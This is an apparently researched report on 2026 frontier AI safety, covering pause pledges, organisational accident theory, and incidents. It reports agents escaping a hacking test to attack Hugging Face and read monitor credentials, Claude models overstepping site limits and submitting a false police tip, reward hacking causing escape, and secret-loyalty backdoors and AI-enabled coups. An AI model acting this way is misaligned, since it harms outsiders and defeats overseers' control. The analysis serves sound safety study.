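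Competition may at first have helped to spread such policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it announced version 3.0 of its policy. Anthropic also credits these policies with influencing later laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two lists differ most on AI that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself no longer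 promises a result, as it did in the old policy. It instead commits to researching better security, keeping and analysing records of all its critical AI development, testing its models' alignment systematically and publishing reports for outsiders to review.

Anthropic's stated reason closely resembles the logic of the race models. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive, who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

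Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, disagree about whether the early commitments meant that a company would pause alone. Anthropic's did, since version 3.0 of its policy says that the previous version applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

Anthropic replaced the old promise with other commitments. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, has to submit some of these reports to outside experts, and publicly grades itself on a list of safety goals. It also promises to follow its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had gone through four more revisions by 8 July.

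Since 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. The Future of Life Institute found that by June 2026, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. The institute's reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

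Other standards rose over the same period. The leading developers promised to examine more dangers, even as they weakened their promises to stop if they found one. They published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover misalignment and models that only its own staff use, and Meta added provisions on loss of control.

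### What the companies held back

The weakened pledges were not a reliable guide to the leading companies' conduct in 2026. Several times, the companies stopped when their models became dangerous instead of continuing as the pledges implied they would.

Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and web browser. The company did not offer it to the general public. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a version that blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, according to The Next Web. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended, citing national security. Anthropic had earlier given up a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted military use of its models, although the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised the military work it did accept.

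Both leading companies then interrupted their own research.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it held back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI | Staff access to a model built for long tasks, later partly restored | Failures that its earlier tests had not caught |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run indefinitely | The Hugging Face incident and the hacking ability of its coming Astra model |
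| Around 1 September | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
| 30 November | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, in September | Safety and security work |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model, from November to January | A higher safety standard |

OpenAI's publications confirm its pauses. In July, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how the company cut off access to the model, built new tests from its failures and then let a limited number of staff use it again. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the two-week halt in reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns by trial and error. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called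 this slowdown possibly the first public case of a frontier developer delaying a model specifically because of its hacking ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

OpenAI now runs automated monitors on its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests, and estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If staff cannot rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes of an alert, the company expects them to pause the activity.

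Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that each team had to meet security criteria before it could return to product work.

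The November delay is the best evidence of caution, because no accident forced it. It lasts at least six weeks, and Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some of its senior technical leaders. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help build later ones. Amodei announced all this 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when investors had strong reason to want the next model quickly.

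Still, these pauses were short. GPT-6 Astra was on sale before the end of September, weeks after OpenAI had slowed its development. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during its delay, which will recover some of the lost time, although it may extend the delay if its safeguards are not ready in January. Apart from the November delay, most of the pauses followed incidents or failures, so they are better evidence that the two companies respond to clear warnings than that they would pause before one appeared.

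Nor did every developer slow down. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's restraint in August with Meta's acceleration.

A voluntary pause also gives outsiders less to rely on than a pledge. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, did so together under verifiable terms. Within three months, each had paused some work on its own. This was more cautious than their promises required, but it depended on their leaders' judgement at the time. Rivals cannot plan around such decisions, and outsiders struggle to check how they are made. In August, for example, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the central team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it and said that specialists in each type of risk reported to its head of safety,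 according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026).

### Did competition cause the retreat?

The companies blame competition for the weaker pledges, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". These statements are weak evidence on their own, because a company that simply wanted to grow quickly could say the same thing.

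Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 gives several reasons that would apply even to a developer without rivals. Its capability thresholds turned out to be vague. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The strictest safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by this stage, but American politics had turned towards economic growth and competitiveness.

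These problems explain why the old promise had become hard to keep, but not why Anthropic changed the promise rather than its schedule. A developer without rivals could have waited for the laboratory trial before training a stronger model, or stopped until the government could help protect the weights. Anthropic ruled out committing to this because others would have moved ahead. Competition therefore seems to have determined how Anthropic responded to the problems, though it did not cause them.

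The timing supports a more specific version of this explanation, which is that Anthropic weakened its pledge because it expected its rivals not to stop, rather than because one had just overtaken it by cutting corners. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers carried on, "has not yet arisen". In Fudenberg and Koh's model, expecting rivals to carry on can be enough to start a race.

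Which standards fell also suggests that competition played a part. Competition should put the most pressure on precautions that take time, and the companies weakened their promises to pause while publishing longer frameworks and testing for more dangers. However, the law could have produced the same pattern. New rules in California and Europe require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, so the companies had a legal reason to improve their documents but no comparable reason to keep their promises to pause.

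Pressure to earn a return on investment is another explanation, though it is hard to separate from rivalry. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and argues that frontier developers will have to outpace their competitors to profit on that spending. A monopolist with the same debts would also want to sell its next model soon, but it would lose less money from a delay because its customers could not switch to another developer in the meantime.

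Companies under the same competitive pressure take different amounts of care, so competition can't be the whole explanation. The leading developers got the best grades in the index, and those behind them got the worst. That fits the race models in which a leader has room for some caution and a weaker team has to take more risk. It may also reflect the cost of a large safety staff, which smaller companies such as Mistral can less easily afford. Neither explanation works well for Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, or for xAI, whose parent company owns the largest AI data centre. Both could have paid for as much safety work as Anthropic did, so their leaders' spending choices must explain much of the difference.

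## How does a well-meaning team cause an accident?

Money and good intentions do not make an organisation safe. Some of the worst accidents in industry and spaceflight happened to teams that employed safety engineers, followed written procedures and thought they were being careful. Sociologists have studied how this happens for decades, and much of what they found also fits the accidents OpenAI and Anthropic had in 2026.

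### How people get used to a warning sign

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber rings that sealed it had stiffened in the cold. Engineers had found damage to a ring of this kind as early as 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, but the shuttle had come home safely, so they studied the problem and decided they could accept it. When later flights came back with worse damage, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

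A well-meaning team can drift into a large risk through a series of decisions that each look reasonable in the light of the one before. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that the managers responsible for the launch had mostly followed the safety rules, although many people believed they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. This drift is hard for the team to notice because nobody ever decides to take a large risk.

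The officials who made the final decision to launch also did not know that engineers had objected, according to the presidential commission that investigated the accident. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's own managers then withdrew it.

The commission also criticised the schedule. NASA flew nine missions in 1985 and planned to reach 24 a year by 1990, which left too few spare parts and too little time to train crews. A deadline can shorten a test even if nobody cancels it, because it changes what people have to prove. Thiokol's engineers usually had to show that a launch was safe, but that evening they felt they had to show it was unsafe.

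AI developers face similar pressure. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on, faster than it could check them. In some cases a human reviewer dismissed a monitor's warning about a faulty environment as a false alarm. In April Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

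### When the parts interact

Better discipline might have saved *Challenger*, but Charles Perrow, another sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems even good discipline will eventually fail. His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open in March 1979 and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Other readings suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

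Perrow thought two properties made such accidents inevitable in the long run. One is complexity, where parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. The other is tight coupling, where one failure leads to the next before anyone can work out what is happening. Extra safety devices do not always help, because they add parts that can interact in new ways. No style of management suits both properties, because people on the spot need freedom to improvise when something unexpected happens, but fast-moving failures require strict drills and central control.

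### Organisations that rarely fail

Some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant to find out how. These high-reliability organisations follow a strict hierarchy during routine work, but in a crisis they let whoever knows most about the problem decide. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. These organisations also train constantly and keep spare people and equipment.

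They also reward people for reporting their own mistakes. When a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in, the officers sent airborne planes to land elsewhere until someone found the tool. The next day they held a ceremony to commend the sailor.

An early accident at OpenAI showed why AI developers might want workers to be able to stop a training run. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes training a language model to write text that people rated highly. A change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the training favoured text that people would rate lowest. The same error affected the part of the training that keeps text natural, and the model kept writing fluent English instead of gibberish. Because the raters had instructions to give sexually explicit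 text very low ratings, the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the training had finished. The paper suggests a version of the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull to stop production, which would have let any rater halt the run.

Whether such habits are enough is disputed. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the idea on the American nuclear forces, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation and seemed highly reliable. He found many near misses. In one, during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the warning system itself created the danger, as Perrow would have expected. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm for sabotage. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters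 to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

La Porte replied that his group had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident, only that some organisations do far better than theory predicts. Even this claim may not apply to frontier developers. Carrier crews repeat the same operations thousands of times with equipment that engineers understand well, and they don't lose customers to competitors if they land aircraft more slowly. AI developers replace their most important equipment every few months and understand it poorly.

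### What OpenAI's staff saw and decided

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The table uses the dates in OpenAI's technical report.

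| 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access | Did not recognise the wider danger |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 7 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Rebuilt the service and resumed the hacking tests |
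| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by someone unknown | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 and 20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems set off an investigation | Stopped the tests and discovered the link |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own agents, and almost eight weeks from the first sighting in May. Press accounts have sometimes confused the May sighting with the June decision to let the test run. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) distinguishes the two in its body, but its summary reads as if staff saw the escape in May and chose to let the test run. The decision came a month later, after a separate alert, and OpenAI has not shown that the on-call staff knew what the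 other team had seen.

The leaders who handled the crash in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Their staff treated the crash as a security fault in one service and repaired it, which also wiped the board. But the fault also showed what the models would do when they got stuck. OpenAI now thinks that such behaviour does not fit neatly as either a safety or a security incident, so no single team was clearly responsible for it. This resembles *Challenger*, where different people had different parts of the warning. It is less clear whether staff had also grown used to agents misbehaving, because OpenAI has not explained why they thought the June test could go on.

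The tests ran without several protections that OpenAI gives its customers, so safety depended on the isolation of the test environment. The company had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The agents also ran without the public products' standing instructions to stay within bounds, and without a second model to review risky actions. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests.

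The tests made trouble more likely. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI gave some agents far more time to reason than its customers can buy, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join the message board. Training had also sometimes rewarded models for tampering with their surroundings to finish a task.

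OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on 26 August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report says they "could have". In the first wording, OpenAI admits a mistake rather than just a missed opportunity.

The company has since written clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. Besides the 30-minute limit on unresolved alerts, it is building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers. It is also training its models to stop and report when a task is impossible. Seven years earlier, Ziegler and colleagues had asked for a similar power to stop a run.

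### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and the investigators praised its staff for their openness.

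OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all of the data came from the last week. This excluded the sighting in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Both sides agreed on seven questions to investigate, all about the agents and the test. The investigators did not assess the company's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the planned repairs would work. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. Almost everything the public knows about what staff saw and decided therefore comes from OpenAI.

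Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said in a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express that the excluded attack on OpenAI's systems was probably more important for judging the incident's severity. In that attack, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alarm, according to Constantin. Forlini (2026) adds in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. But Wijk and colleagues established that the instructions allowed only one intended way to solve each task, so the agents had reason to know they were breaking the rules.

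The investigators also had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search them. They found that it often accepted the agents' own account of what they were doing. The investigators caught a number of its errors and expect that others remain.

METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic has since come closer to this. For its own incidents, it gave METR at least eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period in question, and access to employees who are allowed to share confidential information.

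### Safeguards missing inside the companies

OpenAI was not the only company with weaker safeguards in its own tests than in its products for customers. On 29 September, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, briefed reporters in Washington about the problem. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports Chan's warning that models inside the companies have often not been through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan thought this might have contributed to some of the recent incidents but named none. He also doubted that the tests companies publish before a release reflect how they actually use their models. If he is right, the published results describe the protected product but not the version that staff use.

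Contractors can sometimes reach unfiltered models too. A few of Anthropic's contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The access lasted several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous requests about biology. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

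Missing safeguards can also lead to smaller accidents that nobody notices. On 9 October Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, including sites belonging to federal, state and local government agencies. In most cases a model had worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

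In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip claiming to remember someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam. The model's instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but nobody had thought to prohibit submitting forms.

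The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it on 28 September, more than ten weeks later. The company had been reviewing old transcripts since July, but it began only after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, but it has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police department called the delay unacceptable. The delay is more worrying than the tip itself when judging the organisation, because a company that needs ten weeks to find a harmless mistake might need as long to find a dangerous one.

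### Negligence, or models that nobody understands?

Some critics see this as ordinary negligence. Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued in the New York Times report republished by The Indian Express that AI companies often ignore safety practices that other industries established long ago. On this view, the companies should have taken familiar precautions, such as checking that the tests were sealed, watching them while they ran and stopping at the first sign of trouble.

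Others think careful teams would have failed too, perhaps a little later. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats the attack as a typical example of an AI system that training had made too eager to succeed. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI blamed alignment as much as security. Before the attack, a METR study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had recorded 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. One careless team is unlikely to explain a problem found at four companies, although all four could share the same bad habits.

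Both explanations can be true of the same accident, because an accident requires a gap in the defences and a model that will use it. But they make different predictions, which a few experiments have begun to test.

One test for negligence is to restore the missing precautions. When OpenAI later gave its agents the instructions and software from its public products, their tendency to attack systems outside the test fell more than 100-fold in some preliminary experiments. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. These results are good evidence of negligence, but weaker than they look. OpenAI had improved the monitors after studying this incident, so the calculation does not show what the older ones would have caught. A hundredfold reduction may also not be enough. If one agent in ten would otherwise attack, one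 in 1,000 still would, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

In July Anthropic described three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the company and an outside partner had left the connection open, and neither noticed for months. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes this as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to think that everything they attacked was part of the exercise.

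In September Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis. Its researchers had restarted the models from points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence available to them. If an honest mistake had caused the attacks, clearer signs that the targets were real should have stopped them. Claude Mythos 5 more readily wrote that it might do real harm, but it carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as a real company, and it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Better instructions might therefore have prevented the accident involving Opus 4.7, but not the one involving Mythos 5.

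Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly sealed. Its change of mind also warrants some caution, because the July diagnosis made its models look better and the September one supports its case for slowing AI development. METR's independent investigation should be a better guide.

Anthropic also tested whether training was the cause by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of the company's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The two explanations therefore overlap, because careless quality control can itself produce a model with bad aims. If thoroughly cleaning the training tasks removed such behaviour, negligence would explain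 most of it. But Anthropic could not find a definite cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, and its tests before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe.

The best test would be for a developer that takes every known precaution to predict how its next model will behave in unfamiliar situations. If the predictions were correct, later accidents would look like carelessness. If serious surprises continued, that would support the view that even careful teams cause accidents. According to Gioino, OpenAI disclosed another escape in late September, only a month after publishing its plan of repairs. This is some evidence that the problem is not simple to fix, although OpenAI had not finished the repairs. Better monitoring also finds more incidents, so a rising count does not necessarily mean that models are getting worse.

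On present evidence, negligence better explains why the harm reached outsiders than why the models tried to do what they did. The distinction will matter more as models improve, because ordinary care protects people only as long as the model can't defeat its containment and monitoring.

### How large could an accident be?

None of these incidents killed anyone, but they do not show how bad a future one could be. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how to fool an automated grader, and further damage would have done little to help them. A few refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the others would have done something worse in different circumstances. Some restraint, a narrow goal or a lack of opportunity could have limited the harm, and these would give very different protection against a more capable model.

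None of METR's 44 incidents became a catastrophe, but that does not establish how dangerous such incidents are. If each had the same independent chance of becoming a catastrophe, the record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance above about 7%. That calculation also assumes that future models will resemble past ones. Most small incidents had no plausible way to grow, so it would also be wrong to treat every one as a near-catastrophe.

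Nuclear power had the same difficulty. The accident at Three Mile Island released little radiation, largely because a strong containment building surrounded the reactor. Chernobyl's reactor had no comparable building, and when it exploded seven years later, it spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Engineers could learn a great deal from Three Mile Island about confusing control panels and poor training, but they could infer almost nothing from its size about how large the next accident would be.

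## What could a developer with harmful aims do?

Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic wanted the accidents of 2026, and both companies tried to prevent more. Someone with harmful aims would do the opposite and hide what was going wrong. That person could be a company's leader, an employee who can alter a model, or an official in a government that controls a developer.

### Why more people would want power than destruction

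A group that wants mass killing, like Aum Shinrikyo, could hardly afford to build frontier AI, and it would also have to hide its aim from the thousands of people it hired. Someone who wants power, by contrast, can offer colleagues, investors and generals a share of it. They may also sincerely believe the world would be better off under their control.

Attempts to seize power are fairly common. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 attempted coups, about half of which succeeded. Most took place in poor countries with weak institutions, so we can't infer much from them about how the leaders of an American or Chinese developer would behave. But they suggest that many people will try to take power when they think they can win.

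A leader doesn't have to start out with this ambition. A developer who thinks a rival would abuse a powerful system has a reason to get control first, like the rivals in Tan's model who each trust only their own system.

A single employee is more likely to aim for destruction than a whole company is. Someone with a grudge could sabotage a model, or pass its weights to criminals or terrorists, without anyone else's agreement.

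### Doing without accomplices

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, including an established democracy. Until now, seizing control has always taken many people. Soldiers have to hold the streets and officials have to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

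A plot is also harder to hide when it involves more people. Suppose each accomplice has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. A plot with five accomplices then has a 90% chance of staying secret, but with 100 accomplices the chance falls to 13%. The same arithmetic underlies the unilateralist's curse, but here it helps protect the public because one unwilling person can be enough to stop the plot.

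Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove this protection. In the first, leaders replace the people they depend on with AI systems that obey only them. For this to work, AI must be able to do the jobs of the people whose refusal would matter, including those that involve physical force. The army, police and ministries must also have handed over so much of their work that the remaining staff cannot stop a coup. Finally, the systems must obey a person even when that person breaks the law. A head of government is best placed to arrange this, because they could order the replacement openly and defend it as a way to save money or keep up with an enemy. But the replacement would be slow and visible, so opponents would have time to object.

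The leader of an AI company has no army, but may supply the AI that an army uses. That AI could have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. It might pass every test and then help with a coup after the army had deployed it. For this to work, somebody would have to train the loyalty into the model without colleagues noticing, and the loyalty would have to survive later training and testing. The model would also have to be deployed where it could affect the outcome, and then act reliably in a situation its maker could not fully test in advance. Davidson and colleagues worry that once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a loyal system could train the next one to share its loyalty without human help.

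A small group might also have sole access to the strongest models, and use them to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons better than anyone else could. To gain power this way, the group would need a large lead, freedom from oversight within the company, and enough time to use the models before others respond. Some exclusive access already exists, as with Anthropic's Mythos, but competitors have so far caught up within months. If AI made research five times faster, a six-month lead would contain as much progress as two and a half years do now. Weapons would still take time to build, so a lead in software would be most useful for hacking and persuasion.

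Plotters in different positions would need different means. A president who already commands the army might need only obedient machines. A chief executive would probably need both exclusive access and secret loyalties. An employee could try to plant a secret loyalty in a model but would struggle to control how anyone used it.

A developer with harmful aims would need the AI to do what they wanted, which developers cannot yet guarantee. A reader of the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. This risk might deter cautious plotters, but reckless ones might go ahead and lose control of the coup to the AI.

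### Can anyone find a secret loyalty?

The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that researchers have neglected this danger and should give it priority. Its definition covers loyalty to a hostile state, a company executive or any other powerful actor, as long as nobody has told the system's operators, auditors or users about it.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted secret loyalties in models to see whether audits would find them. They trained three sizes of an open-weight model to encourage extreme, harmful acts in support of one politician, but only in narrow circumstances. Otherwise, the models behaved like ordinary assistants. The audits tested the models' answers without examining their internal workings. When the auditor did not know whom a model was trained to support, the altered models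 were hard to tell from unaltered ones. Knowing the politician's identity helped, but detection remained poor. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, according to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*.

These loyalties were crude, which makes the result harder to interpret. In samples of 20, the three altered models showed the planted behaviour only 40% to 50% of the time, while the smallest unaltered model gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts 70% of the time. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from weak models giving extreme answers even without a planted loyalty. A loyalty that works half the time would also be of little use in a coup. In a more capable model, a planted loyalty might work more reliably and be harder to detect, but nobody has shown this in a frontier model.

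To find out which audits work, researchers need models whose hidden behaviours are already known. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation, and does not disclose it when asked.

Auditors do better with more access. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an earlier exercise in which four teams searched for an aim that researchers had hidden in a model. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The sample is small, and the teams knew there was something to find, but the result suggests that a company should not rely on auditors who have only the access that customers have.

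Preventing a secret loyalty may be easier than finding one. The forum post *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that accidental misalignment can arise without anyone intending it, whereas someone has to insert a deliberate loyalty. A company can limit who may change the training process, require several people to approve each change, and keep records that would reveal tampering later. These controls should work fairly well against an employee or an intruder, but they are much weaker against the company's leaders, who may be able to approve their own changes, choose the reviewers and delete the records.

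### What happened to Grok

The best-known case of insiders secretly changing a chatbot's behaviour happened at xAI. In February 2025, users discovered standing instructions for xAI's chatbot, Grok, to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee who thought the change would help had made it without asking anyone.

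On 14 May, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and bypassed its review process. The company promised to publish the instructions, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor Grok's answers day and night.

Twice in three months, a single change that bypassed proper review altered what Grok, a widely used system, told the public. After the February change, xAI either didn't fix its checks or fixed them badly. Users caught both changes quickly, but both were easy to catch. Grok's instructions were ordinary text that people could get it to reveal, and the May change made its answers obviously strange. A loyalty trained into a model's weights would not appear in any written instructions, and a careful plotter would avoid making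 the model's answers strange.

In July 2025, xAI's new model, Grok 4, was found to look up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some controversial questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI called this unintended and said it happened because the model knew who had made it. If xAI is right, a model can favour its owner without anyone planning it, so an auditor cannot conclude from such behaviour alone that someone put it there deliberately.

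### Who can overrule the chief executive?

Controls on staff do little good if the person giving the orders has harmful aims. Companies differ greatly in who could stop that person.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Main check on the leader | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An independent trust elects four of seven, and the founders' share decides the rest | The trust can replace its four directors | The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself |
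| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation appoints all of them | The foundation can replace directors and halt a release | Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk, with about 85% of the votes | Almost none within the company | Most shareholders can neither outvote nor easily sue him |

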